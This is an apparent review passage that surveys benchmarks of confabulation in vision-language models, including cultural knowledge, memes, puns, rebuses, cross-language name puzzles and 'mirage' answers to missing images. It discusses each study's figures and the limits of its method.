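Multiple-choice tests also can't show what a model would invent, because the options supply the right name and limit the possible errors to a few wrong ones. Even a complete record of wrong choices would not show whether the model, answering freely, would have named a different dish, said something vague like "fried snack" or made up a history of the recipe. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) reports that GPT-5 chose the right name for 92.7% of the dishes in WorldCuisines, a multiple-choice benchmark. When asked to name dishes, garments and instruments in its own words, it was right 46.5% to 57.6% of the time, depending on its settings. The two tests used different images, so the format doesn't explain the whole gap.

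### Accepting a false alternative

A multiple-choice question also forces the model to pick a single answer. If it judges each answer separately, it may accept both the right one and a wrong one. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark, M2CQA, has 9,990 images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, each with one true statement and two plausible false ones. For a picture of a lantern, the true statement might be that it most likely represents Ramadan celebrations, and the false ones that it represents Christmas Eve or Diwali. GPT-4.1 wrote the underlying questions, and the team removed those that both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without the image.

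The model judges each statement as true or false. The counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR) is the share of images for which it accepts at least one false statement, counting only the images for which it judged the true statement correctly:

CFHR = (A − B) / A

A is the share of images for which the model accepts the true statement, and B is the share for which it also rejects both false ones. Suppose a model is tested on ten images. It accepts the true statement for eight of them, and for six of those eight it also rejects both false statements. Its CFHR is (8 − 6) / 8, or 0.25. The two images on which it rejected the true statement don't count.

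The table gives the rates when Mousi and colleagues asked only for "true" or "false". Modern Standard Arabic is the formal variety used in writing and news, and the dialect figures average Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. The models Fanar-Oryx and AIN received further training on Arabic language and culture.

| Model | English | Modern Standard Arabic | Dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
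| Gemma-3-27B | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| AIN | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The images are the same in every column, so the increase comes from the language of the statements. Some of the increase may reflect poor translation, because all the Arabic versions are machine translations. Small differences also mean little, because two annotators who checked 15% of the items agreed only 77.5% of the time on whether the image supported a statement.

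The CFHR can mislead when read alone. It is 1 for a model that calls every statement true and undefined for one that calls every statement false. AIN was close to the first extreme in dialect, where it accepted 97% of the true statements but rejected only 38% of the false ones. Fanar-Oryx moved towards the second extreme in dialect, where it accepted 71% of the true statements, down from 94% in English, although its CFHR hardly changed between languages.

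Mousi and colleagues argue that counting only images with a correct first judgement separates these errors from simple lack of knowledge. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model that guessed at random would accept half of the true statements. Accepting "Diwali" for a Ramadan lantern also differs somewhat from confabulating, since the model did not make up the false statement. But it does mean that a user who asks "Is this Diwali?" can't rely on a yes, even if the model would also say yes to "Is this Ramadan?"

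The order of answering and reasoning also mattered. In Modern Standard Arabic, AIN's rate fell from 0.55 to 0.35 when the prompt told it to answer and then justify the answer, and rose to 0.66 when it had to reason first. A justification written after the answer cannot change it, so the instruction itself must have lowered the rate, perhaps by making the model more cautious. Most models also accepted fewer true statements when told to answer first, which is consistent with greater caution.

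Mousi and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning first "consistently increases" the rate, but their results do not fully support this. For Gemma-3-27B, reasoning first gave the lowest rate of the three prompts in every language, for example 0.24 in dialect against 0.32 when the prompt asked only for true or false. The paper's main example is also debatable. It uses the statement that Middle Eastern cooks often use star anise and that the pictured chicken biryani visibly contains some. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "true" when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it identified the star anise in the picture but answered "false" on the grounds that the spice is more typical of South and East Asian cooking. Mousi and colleagues count this as an error because the question was meant to be about the image, but the statement as written also makes a claim about Middle Eastern cooking, which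 is the claim the model rejected.

### The same fact in words and in a picture

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests the same cultural fact with three forms of multiple-choice question, all in English, whereas M2CQA varies the language of a statement. In the original form, the model is given a region and must choose a thing, such as a dessert eaten there. In the reworded form, it is given the dessert and must choose the region. In the visual form, it is given a picture of the dessert, which the question calls "this food", and must again choose the region. The benchmark covers everyday life in 16 regions, with 313 question templates and 4,916 generated images.

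Twelve models averaged 54.0% accuracy on the original questions, 52.0% on the reworded ones and 69.8% on the visual ones, where guessing would score 25%. The picture helped, whereas Cohen and colleagues found the opposite for famous people and landmarks. The difference is probably due to what the questions ask. A portrait of Robin Williams doesn't show who his spouse is, but a picture of a dessert may show tableware or a room that suggests a region. The image generator's instructions included the region, so it could add such details. Real photographs seem to contain them too, since accuracy on a comparison set of real photographs differed by only 1.7%.

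On average, the models answered both the reworded and the visual form of a question correctly in 42.19% of cases. Most of the shortfall comes from wrong answers to the reworded questions, although Tan and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the models struggle to connect words and images. GPT-4o answered 63.4% of the reworded questions correctly and 60.8% of questions correctly in both forms, so when it was right in words, it was also right from the picture about 96% of the time. But it failed the reworded form of about a third of the questions it answered correctly from the picture. A correct answer to the visual form is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the dish.

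Accuracy also varied by region. On the reworded questions, the models averaged 77.4% for the United States and 35.5% for North Korea. Tan and colleagues suggest that when a model only weakly associates an item with its region, it answers with a region that appears more often in its training data, which would be another case of substitution.

### A flag in the picture

If models rely on the surroundings, the wrong surroundings should mislead them. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues tested this in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* with a benchmark called ConfusedTourist, which contains 243 items from 57 countries: 181 dishes, 38 garments and 24 musical instruments. The team added another country's flag, a landmark from that country, or both to a picture of each item. They either pasted a small flag or landmark into a corner or had an image generator place the item in a realistic scene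 in the other country. The model then had to give the item's original name and country of origin.

Across 14 model settings, accuracy fell by an average of 8.43% with pasted cues and 17.34% with generated scenes. Flags lowered accuracy more than landmarks did. The table shows how often five of the models named the right country when the flag came from the nearest other country in the collection. For the generated scenes, the last column gives the share of wrong answers that named the flag's country.

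| Model | No added cue | Flag pasted in | Flag in a generated scene | Errors that match the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 66.7% | 49.8% | 37.9% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 34.1% | 24.2% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 31.3% | 19.4% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 31.4% | 24.2% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 19.4% | 14.7% | 97.2% |

The results from pasted flags are more reliable than those from generated scenes, because pasting a flag leaves the dish unchanged, while the generator may have altered some items. The researchers rated a sample of the generated scenes 4.49 out of 5 for how natural they looked, but did not rate whether an expert could still identify the dish. A flag is reasonable evidence in an ordinary photograph, since a dish on a table under a Peruvian flag is quite likely to be Peruvian, but the models were wrong to give the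 flag more weight than the dish.

When a model placed an item correctly without the flag but wrongly with it, the flag kept the model from using knowledge it had, and these errors count as confabulation. The models got a third or more of the items wrong even without a flag, and for those items the flag mostly determined which wrong country they named.

Irawan and colleagues also read some of Gemini's reasoning, which shows how an invented answer can start. In one case the model described a garment as looking West or Central African, favoured the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag, and then tried to identify the Congolese name for that type of clothing. If the garment comes from somewhere else, any Congolese name will be wrong, even if the model has accurate information about Congolese dress.

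The detailed results for GPT-5 suggest that reasoning helps, although the paper reports no significant benefit from reasoning modes. With a pasted flag from the nearest country, GPT-5 placed 49.8% of the items correctly at high reasoning effort and 35.1% at minimal effort. Without a flag, the two settings were only about three points apart. An instruction to judge by the object and ignore its surroundings helped in some cases but not others, and it made one correct answer wrong.

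When a wrong answer didn't follow the flag, GPT-5 most often named India, China or Japan. India and China were also among the three most frequent wrong answers for every other model. Irawan and colleagues suggest that these countries are common in online images and therefore in training data. A tendency to answer "India" would also raise the country scores in IndiaCultureVL-Bench, where that answer is always right.

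### Countries as a stand-in for culture

All of these studies sort culture by country or region to some extent, but borders are a poor guide to culture. About 11% of the traditions in GIMMICK belong to more than one country. National averages can also hide large differences within a country. BLEnD-Vis treats West Java separately from Indonesia, and the models averaged 49.2% on West Java and 61.8% on Indonesia. The annotators for *IndicVisionBench* (2025) recorded whether each image showed something specific to one Indian state, which a benchmark with a single label for India would miss. Mousi and colleagues warn that their results describe a region, not individual countries or the minority cultures within them.

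Suppose a model names the national version of a dish when the picture shows a village's own variety. A benchmark that scores only the country would count the answer as correct, although someone from the village would recognise the substitution.

### Paintings, films and book covers

Works of art are harder to identify than dishes in one respect, because a viewer often has to recognise a particular object and not just its type. *Pothen* (2026) asked models to fill in parts of the catalogue record for museum objects. GPT-4.1-mini gave an American celery vase a Dutch origin and a Delftware workshop. Both answers fit the vase's style, so the model probably recognised the style correctly but inferred a false history from it. One model labelled a small American butter dish European, another labelled it Japanese, and a third labelled it Chinese. *VULCA-Bench* (2026) reports that models confused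 Persian with Mughal miniatures and interpreted earlier works using later artistic conventions.

Free descriptions of artworks show a milder form of the vague label. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models describe 374 museum objects, then had an image generator draw each object from the description alone. Another model, given only the image, named the right culture for 54.6% to 59.1% of the drawings, compared with 52.1% of the original photographs. The drawings were slightly more typical of their culture than the real objects, although the difference was statistically clear for only two of the five models. Only 0.49% of the drawings could be identified as the specific work, compared with 2.67% of the photographs.

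Any bias in the generator towards typical-looking objects can't explain everything, because drawings based on curators' descriptions went through the same process without becoming more typical. For the 230 objects with curators' texts, 32.6% of those texts pointed to a particular object, compared with 7.8% to 13.0% of the models' descriptions. However, curators write for a different purpose and have the museum's records at hand.

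Controlled studies of regional films, cartoons and book covers are scarce, and there doesn't seem to be a test for book covers. One reason is copyright, which makes it harder to create stable film benchmarks, as Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*. Their own test covers storytelling in Hollywood films, and many VLMs scored close to chance on it. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) also uses famous titles, and asks a model to reproduce film posters from memory. For *The Dark Knight*, the model drew all 16 checked details correctly, but when it described the poster in words, it got eight right and six wrong and left out two. If a model invents details about a poster this famous, there is little reason to expect better for one that few people outside a country have seen, but nobody has measured the difference.

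*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) comes closer to the comedy in the constructed example. It tests the translation of subtitle lines from five Soviet comedies that most Russian speakers recognise at once. An audience poll selected the lines as the most memorable, but the test includes no film stills. For cartoons, *Culture In a Frame* (2025) introduces a comics-based benchmark of cultural awareness.

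*Înțelegi românește?* (Masala, Leordeanu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few tests that include a national artwork and popular advertising. Volunteers wrote its 580 questions in Romanian about 232 images. One question is about the meaning of *Revolutionary Romania*, a painting in which a portrait of Maria Rosetti stands for the hopes of the 1848 revolutionaries. Another is about a pictured brand's motto, "Just one more and I'm off", which people know from a commercial. Neither answer is visible in the picture, and a model could easily make up a believable meaning or slogan. But the arts category contains only 15 images and 39 questions, and 15 of those questions require no knowledge of Romanian culture.

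## What happens when the missing link is a joke, a pun or a name in another language?

Recognising everything in a picture is sometimes not enough to explain it. In a made-up example, a picture quiz shows portraits of the composer Johann Sebastian Bach, the tsar Ivan the Terrible and the writer Giovanni Boccaccio, and asks what connects them. The answer is their first name, since Johann, Ivan and Giovanni are the German, Russian and Italian forms of John.

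Suppose a VLM names all three men correctly but then answers that each of them went blind in old age. Bach did lose his sight near the end of his life, but the other two didn't. The model made no error in perceiving or recognising the men. It even wrote their first names in its answer, and it very likely learned in training that Ivan is the Russian form of John. But the question doesn't mention names, and the model instead confabulated a link from the men's lives by extending a fact about Bach to the other two.

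The attribution tree would help little here because it checks one entity and one fact at a time, and the model would probably pass every check.

### A true link that explains nothing

The model might also answer that all three men lived before 1800, which is true but doesn't explain why the quiz shows these three. One way to test a proposed link is to swap one of the portraits. If Dante replaces Boccaccio, the three men no longer share the name John, but they all still lived before 1800, so the date doesn't explain the choice of Boccaccio.

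The statements about the men in this answer are all true, but the answer wrongly implies that the quiz is asking for the date. A user may find this error harder to catch than the story about blindness, because anyone who looks up the dates will find that they fit.

Text-only models made the same kind of mistake in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which tested them on the *New York Times* game Connections. Players sort 16 words into four groups of four. In one puzzle, "mistletoe", "reindeer", "snowman", "stocking" and "candy cane" all suggest Christmas, but "candy cane" belongs with "tiger", "referee" and "crosswalk" as things with stripes. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet put it with the Christmas words, a true link that doesn't solve the puzzle. In another game, Gemini 1.5 Pro grouped "whole", "skim" and "soy" with an unrelated fourth word under "Milk", so the link was false as well.

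Newer models have replaced these, but Connections gives players a way to notice mistakes that a picture quiz with three portraits lacks. If a player picks a wrong group, the remaining words don't fit together.

### Memes with and without a context note

Many jokes depend on a link between what a picture shows and something the audience already knows. In *MemeCULT-1K*, Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model receives that knowledge. They collected 1,000 South Asian memes from Reddit, Facebook and regional meme pages, about a third each in Bengali, English and Hindi. For each meme, annotators wrote three reference explanations and a short context note giving the background a reader needs. Thirteen models then explained every meme in one sentence, once from the image alone and once with the note.

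One meme is about putting on a second long-sleeved top in cold weather, which drags the inner sleeve up to the elbow. Given only the image, a model reported sweat stains around the armpit and explained the joke as being about sweating in sweaters when the season changes. When it was also given the note, it explained the joke correctly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded nine of the models from 1 to 5 for fluency, cultural correctness and relevance to the humour. The average rose from 2.57 without the note to 3.43 with it. Human raters, who graded 100 memes per language, gave averages of about 2.7 and 3.5. Bengali explanations started lowest and generally gained the most. Gemma-3-12B's score, for example, rose from 1.32 to 2.74 in Bengali and from 2.19 to 2.87 in English.

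Some of this gain may come from models rewording the note, which can already contain most of the reference explanation. In a sample entry, the note explains that the meme is about two cricketers making similar mistakes. The reference explanations add little except what the mistake was, breaking the stump before catching the ball.

An automatic measure of similarity to the reference explanations shows the same pattern. With the note, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B scored 67.7 on the English memes, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.4. But an explanation can evidently be close to the reference wording without explaining the joke well, since the judge gave Qwen3-VL-2B's explanations only 3.05 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for those of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

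The memes also depend less on local culture than the benchmark's name suggests. Dipto and colleagues judged that 34% of them require prior cultural knowledge and 17% require recognising a particular entity. Many of the rest show situations familiar almost anywhere, like the bunched-up sleeve. For those memes, the note mostly explains the joke rather than adding a missing cultural fact.

### Errors that remained with the note

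Two annotators sorted the wrong or incomplete explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 12B into seven categories. When an explanation contained several errors, they chose the one most responsible for its failure. Each cell in the table gives the category's percentage of the model's errors in that language, followed in parentheses by the percentage of those errors that the context note fixed. Both figures are rounded to whole numbers.

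| Main error | Gemini, English | Gemini, Bengali | Gemini, Hindi | Gemma, English | Gemma, Bengali | Gemma, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cultural background | 16 (13) | 26 (33) | 17 (21) | 34 (9) | 63 (22) | 49 (19) |
| Wrong entity or reference | 41 (26) | 23 (52) | 39 (12) | 12 (27) | 7 (17) | 8 (7) |
| Linguistic failure | 13 (17) | 20 (39) | 16 (0) | 21 (5) | 12 (15) | 9 (12) |
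| Literal description | 10 (22) | 9 (50) | 7 (0) | 24 (23) | 12 (22) | 22 (25) |
| Incomplete explanation | 10 (22) | 19 (53) | 8 (43) | 3 (33) | 1 (67) | 5 (20) |
| Hallucination | 8 (29) | 2 (0) | 12 (30) | 5 (20) | 4 (36) | 5 (33) |
| Visual grounding failure | 2 (0) | 1 (100) | 1 (100) | 1 (100) | 1 (0) | 2 (0) |

Visual grounding failures, in which the explanation contradicts or ignores what is visible, make up at most 2.2% of the errors. Perception errors may be somewhat more common than that, because the annotators recorded only the main fault in each explanation. One that invented a sweat stain, for example, could be counted under another heading.

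In English and Hindi, Gemini's most common error was a wrong entity or reference. For instance, it could identify a meme's subject as a cricketer but name the wrong player. Gemma more often missed the cultural background altogether, and these cultural gaps accounted for 63% of its errors in Bengali.

The note repaired only 9% to 33% of the cultural gaps, though it should have repaired most of them if missing knowledge fully explained them. Some notes may have left out the fact that mattered. Others may have supplied it, but the model still didn't connect it to the picture, as someone might know that Ivan means John and still fail the quiz. The study can't separate these possibilities. The low repair rates are consistent with the higher grades, because an explanation can improve from 2 to 3 out of 5 and still be wrong.

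The repair rates are also rough. Gemini's percentages fit 84 to 92 errors per language, so its 33% rate for Bengali cultural gaps would mean eight of 24 errors were repaired, and each of its 100% rates would be based on a single error.

Linguistic failures include mistaking Bengali written in Roman letters for English and missing a Hindi pun that depends on switching scripts. The note corrected none of Gemini's linguistic failures in Hindi and only 5% of Gemma's in English, though it corrected a larger share of Gemini's in Bengali. It is easier to explain to a model in a short note who a cricketer is than how a word sounds or what it looks like in another script.

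The "hallucination" row understates the rate of confabulation as defined here, because Dipto and colleagues use the label for invented names, events, backstories and cultural facts but count a wrong entity separately. Confidently naming the wrong cricketer is also a confabulation. Adding the two rows gives 25% to 51% of Gemini's errors, depending on the language, and 11% to 17% of Gemma's. Even these figures are probably too low, since a model that misses a cultural reference may also make up an explanation. A purely literal description is not a confabulation, because everything in it can be true.

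### Finding a pun where there is none

Deciding whether a model has misunderstood a joke takes a reference explanation and some judgement, but if a picture contains no joke, any joke the model finds is invented. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiPun, a benchmark built on this idea, with 445 English picture puns and 890 near-identical non-puns.

One pun shows two pears holding hands above the caption "We make a great pear". The researchers made two non-puns from each pun. The first replaces the pun word with a plain statement of its hidden meaning, as in "We make a great romantic couple". The second uses an unrelated object in both the caption and a new picture, so that two bananas hold hands above "We make a great banana". This is the same test as replacing Boccaccio with Dante, since it removes the link and leaves almost everything else in place.

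Of the puns, 194 depend on two words that sound alike, such as "pear" and "pair", and 251 depend on two meanings of one word, such as a fan that cools a room and a fan who cheers. The table covers the sound-based puns and their non-puns. In the detection task, the models only had to say whether the picture and caption formed a pun. In the explanation task, they also had to explain the wordplay and name the words involved.

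| Model | Puns accepted, detection | Non-puns rejected, detection | Puns accepted, explanation | Non-puns rejected, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.3% | 37.9% | 79.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.9% | 26.8% | 96.9% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 13.4% | 96.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 99.0% | 1.8% | 94.3% | 20.9% |

Qwen classified almost every example as a pun, whether or not it was one, so a test made up only of real puns would have ranked it first in detection, with 99%.

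The last column is the most direct evidence of confabulation, because a model that accepts a non-pun in the explanation task also has to describe the supposed wordplay. GPT-5.1 did this for 9% of the non-puns, Gemini for 31%, Claude for 65% and Qwen for 79%. One of the real puns shows two shoe soles hugging, with the caption "You are my sole mate". When Xu and colleagues changed the soles to bananas and the caption to "You are my banana mate", Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "banana" sounds like "soul". GPT-4o wrote that "banana" in "We make a great banana" refers metaphorically to a pair or team. These errors are unlikely to come from missing knowledge of how "banana" sounds or what it means. The captions resemble familiar puns, and the models made up links to complete the pattern.

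Asking for an explanation seems to help models reject non-puns, but the two prompts differ in other ways. The explanation prompt included definitions of both kinds of pun, a rule that the pun word must appear in the caption, and an instruction to reject any case where the visual and textual meanings were not genuinely linked. The detection prompt included none of these. A third task gave the definitions and asked for the two words, but left out the strict rules and the explanation. GPT-5.1 rejected 76.8% of the sound-based non-puns in that task, but Gemini rejected only 25.0% and Claude 7.2%, slightly fewer than in plain detection. For those two models, the improvement must have come from the rules, the need to explain, or both.

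The wording of the question also mattered. All these figures come from prompts that asked whether the example was a pun. When the prompt asked whether it was a non-pun, GPT-5.1's rejection rate in detection rose from 37.9% to 57.7%. LLaVA's rose from 2.3% to 95.6%, so it mostly agreed with whatever the question suggested.

Half of the non-puns are also ambiguous. When Xu and colleagues replaced "pear" with "romantic couple", they changed only the caption, so the picture still shows a pair of pears. A model that calls this a pun may have noticed the wordplay in the picture, and the detection prompt didn't require the pun word to be in the caption. The banana examples are a fairer test, but the published rates combine both kinds of non-pun.

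Reasoning models were not consistently better. In pun detection, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-30B rejected 10.6% of the sound-based non-puns, compared with 1.8% for the standard version. With the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, the Thinking version rejected only 5.4%, compared with 19.3% for the standard version. Reasoning before answering also had mixed effects in M2CQA.

### Wrong explanations of real puns

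A model can identify a pun without understanding it. One picture shows a rubbish bin wearing a belt, with the caption "What a waist", a pun on "waste". Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking correctly called this a pun but gave "waist" as both the written word and the word it plays on. It explained the humour as a compliment about someone's figure applied to a bin. A benchmark that checked only whether the model identified the pun would have counted this answer as correct.

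The hidden word in a pun is often harder to name than the word in the caption. For sound-based puns that it had accepted, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct named the caption word 90.1% of the time, but the hidden word only 40.7% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 100% and 89.0%. The model can copy the caption word from the text, but must retrieve the hidden word from memory by its sound. In the John quiz, too, the model can easily produce the visible names but has to retrieve the shared one from memory.

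Grading against a single reference explanation can make models look worse than they are. In one example, a bowl of soup goes bowling above the caption "Super bowl". The reference explanation is about two meanings of "bowl", but Gemini 3 Pro explained the pun as a "soup-er" bowl. Xu and colleagues list this as an error, although many people would probably find that reading just as good.

Xu and colleagues also tried a prompt that makes the model check what the picture shows, which words are in the caption, and whether the supposed link in sound or meaning is real. With this prompt, Claude rejected 49.5% of the sound-based non-puns in the explanation task, up from 35.3%, and still accepted 94.8% of the puns. LLaVA's rejection rate for non-puns fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, because it switched from calling almost nothing a pun to calling almost everything one. Training on puns and non-puns raised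 Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct's rejection rate from 20.9% to 94.8%, but its acceptance of real puns fell from 94.3% to 73.2%.

### Rebuses: the right pieces and the wrong phrase

A rebus is a puzzle that spells out a phrase through pictures, letters and their positions. The word "WATER" curving downwards, for example, stands for "waterfall". *Puzzled by Puzzles* (Lee, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on 432 English rebuses. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved about 55%, compared with about 81% for human experts and 22% to 45% for non-experts.

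Under exact-match scoring, o3 solved half of the 78 puzzles that involve sound or wordplay. It solved only eight of the 23 that depend on visual metaphors or cultural references, although 23 puzzles are too few for a precise comparison.

Lee and colleagues tested whether poor vision was to blame by replacing the pictures with detailed written descriptions, which should have helped if the models were mainly misreading the pictures. But the share of puzzles that o4-mini solved fell from 55.6% to 48.0%. The researchers conclude that the main weakness is in reasoning. The result fits that view but doesn't prove it, because a description can leave out a detail needed to solve the puzzle, such as the size of a letter.

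*Reasoning Riddles* (Movva, 2025) examines individual mistakes on 221 rebuses. One puzzle shows a bee on top of the word "SAY", which gives "bee-on-say", or Beyoncé. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both misread "SAY" as "SHY", a perception error. When told the correct word, Opus worked out "bee-on-say" but then answered "essay", although, like any recent language model, it had surely come across Beyoncé's name in training. o3 solved the puzzle, so at least some VLMs can do the task.

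Other answers came with invented reasoning. In one rebus, "PAUL" sits in the middle of "EIGHT", and "Paul in eight" sounds like "pollinate". Sonnet answered "eggplant" and made up an anagram to justify it. Another puzzle arranges "I FELL" in the shape of a tower to suggest the Eiffel Tower. o3 consistently answered "I fell down the stairs", which fits the layout but ignores the sound.

A wrong guess at a puzzle is not always a confabulation, since puzzles invite guesses, but the anagram is one because it falsely explains how the letters lead to the answer. Scores that count only the final phrase don't capture this difference.

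Movva also compared prompts. Opus solved 50.7% of the puzzles when it had to describe the picture before answering, and 62.0% when the prompt also gave the puzzle's category and theme. A theme such as "music and songs" would have narrowed the search considerably for Beyoncé. Lee and colleagues told models only which types of thinking each puzzle required, such as spatial reasoning, and o4-mini gained just 1.6 points. The studies used different models and puzzles, but together they suggest that a hint about the answer's subject helps more than a hint about how to find it. The John quiz would probably become much easier if the question mentioned names.

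Smaller open models do far worse. *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* (Kasaei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 1,164 rebuses, and the best gave the exact phrase 8.1% of the time. The study did not test the closed commercial models.

### When the link crosses languages

Translation can remove the link that makes a joke work. The joke "A baseball player was a thief. He was always trying to steal" is funny only in a language that uses one word for robbery and for running to the next base. In *Can visual language models resolve textual ambiguity with visual cues?*, Chung, Lim and colleagues (2024) tested whether a picture can help a model restore such a link. They had bilingual annotators translate 1,000 English puns into German, French and Korean so that the double meaning disappeared. The models then had to reconstruct the English pun from the translation, with or without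 a picture that illustrated both meanings.

The picture raised GPT-4's success rate from 44.2% to 57.9% for German, from 52.3% to 55.9% for French and from 52.3% to 61.3% for Korean. Even with the picture, GPT-4 reconstructed only 46% to 52% of the puns that join two differently spelled words, but 65% to 70% of those that use two meanings of one word. This fits the MultiPun finding that models have trouble retrieving a hidden word by its sound.

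Chung and colleagues had an image generator draw both meanings into each picture, which gives the models more help than an ordinary cartoon, where the artist may show only one meaning and leave the reader to supply the other. They also counted successful reconstructions but didn't record what the models invented when they failed.

*Eye-Q* (Najar, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the portrait quiz. It has 1,343 picture puzzles, 322 of which require moving between English and Persian. For instance, the picture may suggest a word in one language, while the answer is a word in the other that sounds similar or has a similar spelling. Across six models and four kinds of prompt, the best score on these puzzles was 29%, compared with 60% on the English ones.

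The gap between 29% and 60% overstates the effect of crossing languages. Najar and colleagues wrote the English puzzles themselves and had AI systems draw them, while the cross-language puzzles come from a Persian mobile game, so the two sets may differ in difficulty for other reasons. The purely Persian puzzles are a better comparison because they come from the same game. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on both sets, with 43% on the Persian puzzles and 29% on the cross-language ones. In both cases, the prompt revealed a quarter of the answer's letters as a hint.

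Names cause a related difficulty. One name can refer to several entities, as "Georgia" refers to both a country and a US state, and one entity can have several names, as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same team. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested how well text-only models keep entities apart internally by measuring whether each entity's representations formed a separate cluster. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 with ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 with entities that have several names over the whole range of difficulty, although the two ranges are not directly comparable.

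The models did noticeably worse when an entity's names looked very different. Sakata and colleagues measured this difference by counting the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another, dividing by the length of the longer name, and averaging over all pairs of names. Every model's score dropped when the result was above 0.8, as it is for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on such cases.

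If capital letters are ignored, Johann and Ivan differ by four letter changes, and Giovanni differs from each of them by four. Divided by the length of the longer name in each pair, these differences average 0.56, well below the level at which the models had trouble. But spelling is a poor guide to shared origin. Johann is closer to Jonas, a different name (three changes), than to Ivan, a form of the same name (four), so a model has to have learned that Johann and Ivan are connected.

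The quiz also requires something that Sakata and colleagues did not test. A model should recognise Bach, Ivan and Boccaccio as three different people, but to solve the quiz it must also notice that their first names are forms of the same name.

No study appears to have tested whether VLMs can spot a name shared across languages in a set of pictures. Such a test would need a text version that lists the three names, to check that the model can find the connection when it doesn't have to recognise anyone. It would also need sets in which one portrait breaks the link, such as Bach, Ivan and Dante. If a model still explained that set by a shared first name, it would have invented the connection.

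## What happens when the image calls for a specialist?

Someone who has never heard of the comedy can describe the film still correctly, but most people could not do the same for a chest X-ray. A radiologist sees a flattened diaphragm or a faint patch in one lung where a lay viewer sees only grey shapes.

Specialist images, like pictures of regional festivals, can show rare subjects that appear in few training images, so models tend to name a more common subject instead. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 often diagnosed pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung when the scan showed a rarer disorder. This is like mistaking Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City. Specialist fields also have a large written vocabulary, which a model can learn from text and use even if it gets nothing from the picture. Researchers have removed the picture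 to test how well models can answer with that vocabulary alone.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, including X-rays, tissue slides, birds, paintings and licence plates. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers counted a mirage when a model answered without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt.

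The models, which included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps, but they returned when a line of text was added stating that the message had one attachment.

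When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that did not exist, GPT-5 answered kidney and mentioned its filtering units and tubules, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and mentioned its branching fibres. Each description is accurate for that tissue. Gemini 3 Pro attributed a missing painting to Giotto and analysed its style over several paragraphs.

In a mirage, the model lacks the image rather than the background knowledge, so it is not quite a confabulation in the sense used here. But it shows that a model can write a convincing expert description without an image. An expert tone is therefore no evidence that the model used the image.

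In medicine, the invented findings were often alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a skin photograph, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray and tissue slide, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. Many answers were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall more named a disease, and heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most frequent. The prompt partly encouraged this by stating that an image was attached and asking for a final diagnosis, but a patient whose upload failed might send a similar message.

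Newer models behave similarly. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired each question in turn with its own image, another image from the same dataset, an image from a different dataset, and a black rectangle. They report mirage rates of 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4. These rates are shares of all inputs, a quarter of which were valid, so the highest possible rate was 75%. Claude answered 76% of the invalid inputs and GPT-5.4 answered 97%.

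Some of those answers may have been reasonable. "Is there fluid in the lungs?" makes sense for any chest X-ray, but an answer about the wrong patient's X-ray counted as a mirage. Even if we exclude every swap within a dataset, Claude must have answered at least 65% of the other invalid inputs, and GPT-5.4 at least 95%.

The same models did much better when also told to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank. Claude then accepted 15% of the invalid inputs and GPT-5.4 24%. They can usually detect the problem, but often don't report it unless prompted to check.

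### Everyday photographs, X-rays and slides

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six existing benchmarks with and without the images. They defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

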